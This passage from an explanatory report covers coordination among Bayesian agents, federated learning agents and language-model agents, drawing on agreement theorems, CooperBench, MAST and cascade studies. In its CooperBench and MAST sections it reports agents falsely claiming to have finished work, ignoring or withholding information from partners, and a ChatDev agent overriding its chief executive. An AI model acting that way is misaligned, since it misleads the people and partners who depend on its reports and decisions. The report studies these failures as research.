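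| 2 | Agent 2: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where agent 2 would now have said 0 |
| 3 | Agent 1: 1/3 | 4, where agent 1 would now have said 1 |
| 4 | Agent 2: 1/3 | None |

The first two announcements tell neither agent anything new about the state. Agent 2 already knew that it wasn't 7, 8 or 9, and agent 1 already knew that it wasn't 5 or 6. But they change what agent 1 would announce next if it had observed {4, 5, 6}. After turn 2, it could rule out 5 and 6, so it would be certain that the state was 4 and would announce 1. Agent 1's unchanged announcement of 1/3 therefore shows that it observed {1, 2, 3}. Agent 2 can then rule out 4 and lower its own posterior to 1/3.

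Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall that two rational agents in such an exchange may repeat two different probabilities for any given number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They also prove that any finite series of announcements could be the start of a rational conversation, unless one agent claims certainty, by announcing 0 or 1, and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, the first four announcements are all 1/4 and the next two are 3/4. An observer who sees only the announcements therefore usually can't tell whether the agents are reasoning badly.

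Approximate agreement doesn't need a long conversation. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves an upper limit on the number of messages that two agents need to bring their estimates within a chosen distance of each other with high probability. The limit doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it quadruples when the distance is halved. Calculating the right messages is harder, and Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes so long when the distance is small that he calls it impractical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces full Bayesian rationality with weaker conditions that an efficient algorithm can meet.

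Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the agents have used all their evidence. Suppose a door is unlocked exactly when two switches are in the same position, and each switch is set to up or down by a separate coin flip. Robot A can see one switch and robot B the other. Each announces a probability of 1/2 that the door is unlocked, so they agree at once, and further announcements change nothing. If they had instead told each other the positions of their switches, both would have known whether the door was unlocked. Liang gives an abstract version of this example. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) is about the conditions under which agreement does combine what both sides know.

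### Repeated averaging

Bayesian agents have to consider everything the others might have observed and what they would have said in each case. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot studied a much simpler rule, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' latest estimates. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) notes that, under mild conditions, the agents converge on the same estimate.

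Agents that average their estimates often converge on the wrong one. In the example with nine states, agents that gave both estimates equal weight would average 1/3 and 1/2 and agree on 5/12, although their combined evidence supports 1/3. Aaronson points out another difference between averaging and Bayesian updating. Suppose Bob puts the chance of some event at 5%, and Alice hears this and still says 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because hers already takes his into account. Under equal averaging, Bob would move only to 47.5%.

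Averaging goes wrong partly because it counts the same evidence many times. Suppose that three robots with equally good sensors measure a doorway. A and C can each talk only to B, and in every round each robot takes the plain average of its own estimate and those it can hear. These are their estimates in centimetres:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own measurement** | 78.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| **After one round** | 81.5 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
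| **After two rounds** | 80.9 | 81.1 | 80.9 |
| **In the end** | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

After one round, B has the average of all three measurements, 80.3, which is the best available estimate. In the next round, B hears 81.5 from both neighbours and raises its estimate above 80.3. But the neighbours' estimates are higher only because they include B's own measurement of 85, which B is now counting again. B's measurement ends up with 3/7 of the total weight instead of 1/3.

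The distortion grows with the number of connections. If one robot were linked to ten others that could hear only it, its measurement would get about 35% of the weight, although it is one of 11 and should get only 9%. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) explains in the same way why well-connected people have more influence than their accuracy justifies. Listeners who fail to allow for repetition are persuaded more by people whose views reach them by many routes.

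Averaging can still work well in large groups. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that if the initial estimates are right on average and no agent has too many connections, the final estimate will be close to the truth in a sufficiently large network. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes the limit on connections as a form of egalitarianism. In a small group, the robots could avoid the problem by labelling each measurement with the name of the robot that made it, so that each robot could store the three measurements and count each one once.

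### Can language-model agents exchange probabilities?

When language-model agents tell each other only what they would do, they leave out how close the decision was. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to show how this can lead to the wrong decision. Alice and Bob hold different clues to a yes-or-no question. In one case, Alice's first clue puts the probability of "yes" at 0.70. Bob's clue lowers it to 0.55, and Alice's second clue, which she can interpret only together with Bob's, lowers it to 0.45, so they should answer "no". If they exchange only answers, Alice says "yes" and so does Bob. Bob would also have said "yes" if his clue had raised the probability to 0.85, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and sticks to "yes". With these numbers, exchanging answers leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time, while exchanging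 probabilities always leads to the right one.

An agent can rely on a probability stated by another agent only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, moves given a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. Language models are often overconfident. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (2026), the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy in all four arrangements compared. Models may also shift their reports toward whatever they heard last, so an agent that has just shared its opinion may hear it repeated and mistake it for independent support.

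Shi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on small mazes. Two agents each saw half the squares and exchanged messages for four rounds before each move. For three of the models, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, and for the fourth it worked only slightly better. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, based on the report itself and the message before it. The correction at least doubled the average success rate compared with the uncorrected probabilities.

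Part of that gain had little to do with exchanging evidence, because the exit was always at the bottom right and the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude correction that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better, so it had probably learned more than this bias. Success also remained far below that of small networks trained specifically on such mazes.

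Sending more text did not help. When the researchers passed GPT-4.1-mini's or GPT-5.4-nano's full responses to the partner, the pairs solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze. Both are small models, and stronger ones may use long messages better.

### Averaging what each agent has learned

A probability answers only one question. Agents that have learned a skill from experience may want to share all of it, and if they use neural networks, they can do so by combining the networks' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known method, federated averaging, in 2016. It lets many phones train one model together, for example to predict the next word, without sending their users' text to a central server. Each round has four steps:

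1. The server sends the current parameters to a selection of phones, called clients.
2. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. The clients send back their new parameters and keep the data.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more data, and starts the next round from the result.

Training for longer between rounds reduces how much clients need to communicate. McMahan and colleagues' method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one that combined the clients' results after every training step. But if the clients' data differ, longer training also makes their models diverge, a problem known as client drift.

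A model with a single parameter *w* shows how this happens. Suppose that two clients have equal amounts of data, and that training tries to make their losses as small as possible:

Client 1's loss = *w*²/2

Client 2's loss = 9(*w* − 10)²/2

Client 1 does best with *w* = 0 and client 2 with *w* = 10, but client 2's loss rises nine times as steeply as *w* moves away from its optimum. The slopes of the two losses are *w* and 9(*w* − 10). The total loss is lowest where the slopes add up to zero:

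*w* + 9(*w* − 10) = 0, so *w* = 9

If each client trains until its own loss is as small as possible, the clients send back 0 and 10, and the server averages these to 5. The total loss there is 125, compared with 45 at the joint optimum. More rounds don't help, because both clients start each round from 5 and return to 0 and 10.

The average is wrong because client 2's answer, 10, shows where its loss is lowest but not how fast the loss rises elsewhere. If the clients also sent the steepness of their losses, the server could give client 2's answer nine times the weight of client 1's and get the right result, 9, immediately. For a large network, however, a full description of the loss's curvature would be far too big to send.

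The simplest correction is to train less between rounds. Suppose each training step changes *w* by one-tenth of the slope. With one step per round, the shared value settles at exactly 9, because the server is then in effect averaging the slopes. It settles at about 8.4 with two steps, 7.1 with five and 6.1 with ten.

FedProx, which Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes each client for moving away from the server's value. This reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. In the example, a penalty of half the squared distance moves the result from 5 to about 6.4, even if each client trains fully, and a penalty nine times as strong moves it to 8.3. But stronger penalties slow learning.

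SCAFFOLD, by Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), corrects the direction of each step instead. Each client estimates how its slope differs from the average slope and subtracts the difference. At *w* = 9, client 1's slope is 9 and client 2's is −9, so the average is zero and neither client moves after the correction. This takes extra communication because the clients and the server must exchange the corrections as well as the parameters.

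None of these corrections protects against a client that sends a false result. If one of ten clients with equal weight reported 1,000 when the others reported 9, the average would be about 108. A server can limit the damage by using the median, which would stay at 9, but it would then also ignore honest clients whose data are unusual.

### One network for several agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn together from rewards, a designer can give all the agents the same network instead of averaging separate ones, an approach called parameter sharing. Each agent feeds its own observations into the network and acts on the output, and training uses every agent's experience. Ten robots collect ten times as much experience per hour as one, and a mistake by any robot changes how all of them behave.

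Robots that share a network can still act differently because they see different things. Sharing works poorly when agents that see the same thing should do different jobs. Suppose one robot must hold a door while another goes through. If both feed the same observations into the same network, they have the same probability *p* of holding the door, and the chance that exactly one holds it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A common solution is to add each agent's number to its input, so that the network can learn that robot 1 holds the door.

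Agents that learn separately also have to adapt to each other's changing behaviour. While robot A is learning which side to take in a corridor, robot B is changing its habits too, so an action that earned A a reward yesterday may cause a collision today. Training the agents with a centralised critic makes it easier to tell which action caused the result. But *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that such a critic isn't always better than separate ones, and that it can mislead training if it evaluates actions using a true state that the agents can't see.

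Language-model agents that run on the same model share its parameters. But these normally stay fixed while the agents work, so what one copy finds out reaches the others only as text.

### Notes, skills and memories

The simplest way to share text is to leave notes. Carlini's compiler-writing agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so he had them keep files on the state of the project. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents similarly passed a dossier to one another.

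When there are too many notes to read, a retrieval system selects some of them. After each task, an agent stores a record of the problem, what it did and perhaps how it turned out. When an agent starts a new task, the system finds records of the most similar past tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions. A skill is a more polished kind of record. In the format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025, a skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes programs. The agent at first sees only a short description of each skill and opens the rest when the skill seems relevant.

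*SkillsBench*, a benchmark published in February 2026, measured how much such skills help. Skills that people had selected raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, though they lowered it on about one task in five. Skills that the models wrote themselves did not help on average. But the models had to write them before attempting the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents can pass on useful lessons from experience.

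Shared experience can also spread errors. Zidi Xiong and colleagues found in 2025 that when a stored task closely resembles a new one, language-model agents tend to produce an answer similar to the stored one. If that answer was wrong, the new one is likely to be wrong too, and once the agent stores it, the memory contains two records that appear to support each other. This resembles the repeated counting in DeGroot averaging, and it can contribute to cascades. Adding records selectively and deleting poor ones later improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything. The study covered agents that reused their own records. An agent reading a shared memory may not know which agent wrote a record or whether anyone checked the result, so each record should include that information.

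## Why do agents with the same goal still get in each other's way?

Game theorists can use games with only two or three moves to show why agents with the same goal fail to coordinate. Some of the same causes appear when language-model agents write software together.

### Several good plans

The simplest cause is having more than one good plan. If the two delivery robots in the corridor each choose at random whether to keep left or right, they collide half the time. With ten equally good options, they would match only one time in ten. Robots that meet repeatedly can choose at random until they match, then stick to that choice as their convention.

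Other tasks require similar agents to do different things, as when one robot must hold a door for another. If two driverless cars running the same program meet at a gap wide enough for only one, both may wait or both may go. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, cite a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars hesitated at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who soon go first, but two equally cautious cars can block each other.

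To get past each other, the cars have to break the symmetry between them. They could use a difference that both can see, such as which car is going uphill. Or each could toss a coin and go on heads. If both wait, or both start and have to stop, they toss again. Each round has a one in two chance of sending exactly one car, so this takes two rounds on average.

### The climbing game

Agents can also miss a plan that is clearly the best. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in 1998 with their climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the two choices.

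| | B: action 1 | B: action 2 | B: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A: action 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best result is 11, but the agents don't know the table and have to learn from the payoffs they receive. At first, each agent's partner chooses more or less at random, so A's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and B's earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore start to favour action 3, which gives them 5 when both choose it.

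B then discovers that action 2 yields 6 as long as A keeps choosing action 3. Once B has switched, A does better by switching to action 2 as well, which raises their payoff to 7. This is an equilibrium, because an agent that tries action 1 alone gets −30. The payoff has risen from 5 to 6 to 7 with one agent changing its action at a time, but the agents can reach 11 only if both change at once. If B might otherwise stay with action 2, A should try action 1 only if it is more than 77% sure that B will do the same.

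Two agents that could read the table and talk could easily agree on action 1. Agents that learn separately by trial and error can get stuck on the safe action, because it looks best for as long as the partner is unpredictable.

### Cooperating with a stranger

Agents that train together can develop a convention that may be useless with a partner trained elsewhere. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a test for this, called zero-shot coordination. Developers train their agents separately and may agree on a general training method, but not on how to play any particular game. The agents then have to cooperate the first time they meet.

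In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with a copy of itself, a method called self-play, learns to pull one of the nine and gets a perfect score. But which of the nine it learns depends on chance, so two agents from separate training runs would match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11.

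Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the labels of the nine interchangeable levers for one of the players during training, so one player's lever 3 might be the other's lever 7. Always pulling lever 3 now earns only 1/9 on average, while the tenth lever, which has no equivalent, still earns 0.9. Every agent trained this way learns to pull the tenth. The agents give up a tenth of the best reward so that they can cooperate with partners they didn't train with. The method requires the developer to know which options are interchangeable.

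### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Language-model agents can read a game's rules and reason about their partner without any training on that game. Hayler and colleagues tested whether this is enough for zero-shot coordination. In one of their games, Cat & Dog, a wall separates Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game and take a point or less.

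If Alice and Bob read the light the same way, they earn 10, and if they don't, they lose 10. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob will read it her way. Without a prior agreement, she has little reason to put the chance above 50%, because "on" could equally well mean cat or dog.

Many of the agents used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning was inherently better and decided that "on" meant cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. In games between different models, the average score was well below the guaranteed 5. Three models, including the very large Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. The much smaller Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall.

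The researchers then told each agent that its partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural meaning could now have used that meaning to earn 10. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. In the remaining cases it now turned the light on for both animals, as though it shared a code with its copy, although it had no usable code.

Hayler and colleagues tested two models on nine problems, pairing each model with a copy of itself. An attempt counted as a failure if its score fell to a very low threshold, such as zero.

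| Problem | Grok 4.1 Fast failed | GPT-5.2 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% | 9% |
| Choose the same one of many equally good cells in a grid | 34% | 22% |
| Signal which card you hold; one code is best | 23% | 10% |
| Signal which card you hold; two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
| Cross a fragile bridge that can't hold both players for long | 14% | 10% |
| Develop a code over ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
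| The same, with scrambled signals | 8% | 14% |
| Change places in a narrow tunnel | 0% | 2% |
| Choose the same lever although each player sees different numbers | 2% | 2% |

The researchers consider the failure rates in the first seven problems high because they expect almost no failures in games this simple. Some of these rates are based on only 50 attempts.

Language models can also write a complete program for both roles before the game starts. In Cat & Dog, such programs scored 9.75 on average when one program played both roles, but −0.5 when the two roles came from different models' programs. Many programs matched the animals to the light's states by order, but they used different orders. Some paired cat, the first animal, with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order isn't reliable either, because in German the word for dog (*Hund*) comes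 before the word for cat (*Katze*).

But labels sometimes help programs by different models coordinate. In the card problem with two equally good codes, such programs averaged 9.5 out of 10 because nearly all of them matched letters to numbers in the usual order. A method that ignores the labels would have chosen the safe option, which scores 8. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point. Coordination gets harder when two options stand out. In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward and a different one had a big red arrow. The programs could have coordinated using either feature, but Claude Opus 4.5's followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's consistently chose the higher reward.

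### Can more reasoning make coordination worse?

When GPT-5 mini played Cat & Dog with a copy of itself, it averaged 3.2 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.9 at its highest. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the model more likely to imagine a shared convention and rely on it. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores at the three settings (1.2, −0.8 and 0.4) are too close together to show a trend, given the spread of results.

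Reasoning helped newer and more capable models by different amounts. When Claude Opus 5 played Alice, it never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but removed it 74% of the time at its highest. The figure rose from 26% to 49% for Grok 4.5, and only from 6% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol chose this safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. This test recorded only Alice's choice, so it doesn't show how often pairs of these models would have failed.

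A short shared instruction helped more than extra reasoning. The instruction was to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. With it, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in Cat & Dog, although each pairing played only five games. But it made the agents too cautious elsewhere. In the ten-round game, where they had time to develop a code, Grok's average fell from 96 to 50 because it kept taking the safe option. On the fragile bridge, its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as each player waited for the other to go first.

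### CooperBench

In these games the agents had little or no way to talk. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could message each other at any time while programming. Its 652 tasks use 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. The features usually require changes to the same or closely related parts of the code, but they are compatible, which the researchers proved by writing a joint solution.

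Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code. It can take up to 100 actions, including sending messages. At the end, the benchmark merges the two sets of changes, using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 that split two features between them succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to add both. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that agents have enough spare effort to coordinate on easy tasks, and that even a single agent often fails the hardest ones.

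This comparison favours the single agent, which can read both descriptions and see all the code it has written. The partners can't see each other's work until the end, whereas human programmers usually combine their changes more often. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams normally gain from extra members, but they did not test people on these tasks. CooperBench therefore shows how much agents lose when they can communicate only through messages, and they may lose less in a shared workspace.

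In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, as in the benchmark's usual design, part of this decline would come from the extra work. If each feature succeeded independently at the same rate as in the pairs, groups of three would succeed about 57% of the time and groups of four about 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that larger groups also coordinated less well.

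### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues found that letting agents message each other did not significantly change success rates for any of the five models they tested, even though the agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages.

The messages did substantially reduce merge conflicts for four of the five models. In a merge conflict, both agents change the same part of the code in different ways. Pairs that discussed a plan in their first messages had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often and asked fewer questions for each plan they proposed. These are correlations, and the researchers think questions may be a sign that a pair is already in trouble.

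Agents can avoid a merge conflict by agreeing on where each will edit, but for the program to work, they must also agree on what they are building. Suppose two agents add features to the part of a program that saves images. They agree that one will edit lines 10 to 20 and the other lines 21 to 40, and their changes merge cleanly. But one assumes that saving alters the original image, while the other assumes it works on a copy. The combined program then fails, although both kept to their agreement. In a real case from the study, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code should use.

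Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely and assigned each one a main cause:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly explained its work, but its partner acted as if that work did not exist. One agent said exactly where it would insert a set of filters, and the other went ahead without allowing for them.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
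- In 26%, the communication itself broke down. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, so both carried on with their own assumptions.

Fifty attempts are too few to rank the causes reliably, but many of the failures happened after the agents had exchanged the relevant information. Similarly, in Yao and colleagues' purchasing game, giving agents full details of their partner's projects hardly changed how often they abandoned an agreement.

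Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the first problem, though they did not test this. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them. An agent in CooperBench can't check its partner's claims, since the partner's code is on another machine, but it has to rely on them to do its own work. In successful attempts, the agents sometimes made promises that left little room for doubt. They named the exact lines each would edit, or one offered a choice between two complete plans and the other picked one.

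Models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are better programmers and would probably do better on these tasks, both alone and in pairs. The gap may remain, though, because the results from Cat & Dog suggest that greater general ability doesn't reliably improve coordination.

### A catalogue of failures

CooperBench is designed to require coordination. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong in existing systems, using seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In its tests, the teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the framework.

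Six experts first read 150 traces, which are complete records of a team's work and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They named the problems they found without starting from a fixed list. Three annotators then labelled small sets of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This process produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which groups 14 types of failure into three categories.

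OpenAI's language model o1 then applied these labels to 1,642 traces. Its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures they had marked, so the following shares are approximate. They come from the latest version of the paper, and earlier versions give different figures.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished, ignoring its requirements | 44.2% |
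| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring a partner's input, withholding information, drifting off the task | 32.3% |
| Verification | Checking the result badly or not at all | 23.5% |

(The blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* gives the second share, and the third is what remains.)

Two agents can share the blame for a failure. In one trace, an agent that operated a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask either, and the team repeatedly failed to log in.

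Many failures in the largest category can also happen with a single agent, which may repeat itself or fail to notice that it has finished. MAST therefore describes what goes wrong in teams, but it doesn't show how much of it happens because there are several agents. Most of the traces come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to repair ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Giving the chief executive the final say raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%. This suggests that better organisation can help even when the underlying model stays the same. But they conclude that such isolated repairs are often not enough and that reliable teams will need more fundamental redesign.

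A later study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), built its own taxonomy from 3,211 failed attempts. Reading 50 attempts was enough to find all the broad categories, but reading even 2,000 missed some of the 26 detailed categories. The rarest included excessive agreement with a partner and stubborn refusal to change an answer. A developer can therefore learn a team's common weaknesses from a small sample, but may miss rare ones.

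### Do more capable agents share a scarce resource worse?

Agents that reason alike can also get in each other's way when they want the same thing. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied this with a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as electricity. They knew the capacity and recent demand but could not exchange messages. Each agent tried to maximise its own score, so the study tested a mixed-motive setting rather than agents with the same goal.

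In the main comparison, four agents shared two units. Groups of larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requested more than two units in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request a unit, this would have happened in about 31% of rounds.

The coin-tossing agents set a demanding standard, because the scoring encouraged agents to request more often than a coin toss would. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough, or if it held back and there was not, and otherwise lost a point. If all four agents toss coins, a request succeeds when at most one of the other three also makes one, which has a probability of 1/2. Holding back earns a point only when all three others make a request, which has a probability of 1/8. Each agent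 would therefore gain by requesting more often. If all four use the same probability, they reach an equilibrium at about 65%, and demand then exceeds capacity in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that figure, so their result doesn't necessarily show poor reasoning, but the larger models exceeded it.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning see the same patterns in past demand and make their requests at the same time. That can't be the whole explanation for the larger models, which also requested units too often overall. If at least three of the four agents made a request in 72.5% of rounds, average demand was at least 2.2 units, more than the capacity of 2.

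The study doesn't establish that greater ability was the cause. Its 43 runs also differed in the personalities the researchers gave the agents and in how much randomness they added to the agents' choices. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have affected the comparison, and report no confidence intervals. The personalities clearly mattered, because when three agents based on large models shared one unit, demand exceeded capacity in 25% of rounds if all three were told to be cautious and in 89% if all three were told to be optimistic.

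In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports a related experiment with seven agents based on much smaller models. When the shared resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, groups that mixed different models and could learn overloaded it more often than a simple baseline. When it could serve more than about half, these groups almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, simple software, but that with five stations, they would benefit from more sophisticated agents.

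However, the baseline agents had an important advantage. Their designer had set their probability of requesting the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents. The learning agents knew neither number, so under scarcity they had to discover how much there was to share.

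## Why can discussion leave a group with a worse answer than its members had?

Agents that only have to answer a question can coordinate much more simply than agents that write software together. Each can answer alone, and the group can adopt the answer most of them gave. This often works better than relying on a single agent, but the advantage can shrink or disappear once the agents see each other's answers.

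### The case for voting

The mathematical argument for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one. Adding voters makes a correct majority less likely if *p* is below one half and more likely if *p* is above one half, in which case its probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

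If agents err independently and each is wrong on 30% of questions, a majority vote of eleven is wrong on about 8%, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000.

Larger groups do better because adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members helps more often than it hurts. The newcomers can change the result only if it depends on a single vote, which is correct with probability 0.7. In that case, they turn a wrong result into a right one with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147, and a right result into a wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063.

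The theorem assumes that members answer independently. Suppose eleven copies of one language model all give the same answer, right or wrong, to half of the questions and answer the rest independently. Their majority is then wrong 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.078 = 19% of the time, although each copy is as accurate as before. Agents can also lose independence by watching each other.

### How a cascade starts

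The same agents now choose between two answers one after another. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Each agent also sees all the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own clue.

The first agent follows its clue. The second also follows its own clue, even if it points the other way, because the evidence is then balanced. The first two choices therefore reveal both clues. Suppose both agents chose answer X and the third agent's clue favours Y. It knows of two clues for X and one for Y, which makes X 70% likely, so it chooses X. It would also have chosen X if its own clue had favoured X, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, so it and every later agent also choose X. The economists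 Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described such cascades in 1992.

If the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. Each pair of agents therefore has three possible results:

- Both clues are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a correct cascade starts.
- Both clues are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a wrong cascade starts.
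- The clues differ, with probability 0.42, and the next pair begins again.

A cascade eventually starts, and the probability that it is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. That is about twice the error rate of eleven agents voting independently. Adding agents doesn't reduce the cascade's error rate, because together they still rely on little more than two clues.

Copying is reasonable for each agent, because an agent late in the line is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if it used only its own clue. The group does worse than it could because the copying agents never reveal their clues. If each agent had passed on its clue as well as its choice, the eleventh would have known all eleven clues and been wrong only 8% of the time. A single stronger clue can also break a cascade. If a later agent has a clue that is 90% reliable and points the other way, it should follow that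 clue, even if the cascade was correct.

### Thirteen models recommend songs

Language-model agents don't necessarily weigh evidence like the agents in this example. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents respond to earlier choices. The study is modeled on Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded each one.

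The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona, with an age, a country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate populations, which they called worlds:

- In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no information about other agents' choices.
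- In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents each saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with the titles in random order.
- In eight worlds with strong influence, 720 agents each saw the same counts, with the most recommended titles at the top.

Every model's recommendations moved significantly away from its independent choices under both weak and strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues measured the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all the songs. Here *q* is a song's share of recommendations in the independent world and *p* is its share under influence. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. With only two songs, a shift from an even split to 90% and 10% would give 0.37. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

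The early agents strongly affected the outcome. The next table shows how closely songs' popularity under strong influence matched the first 30 agents' choices and the songs' popularity in the independent world. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and the first column covers only the agents who came after the first 30.

| | Match with the first 30 agents | Match with the independent world |
|---|---|---|
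| **Gemma 3 4B** | 0.998 | 0.118 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.986 | 0.149 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.872 | 0.674 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| **GPT-5** | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| **People in Music Lab** | 0.723 | 0.557 |

More capable models resisted herding better. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter fell just short of statistical significance. The worlds of more capable models also differed less from one another. But with only 13 models, the study can't separate the effect of general capability from the effects of size, training or step-by-step reasoning, and it did not include the flagship models of late 2026.

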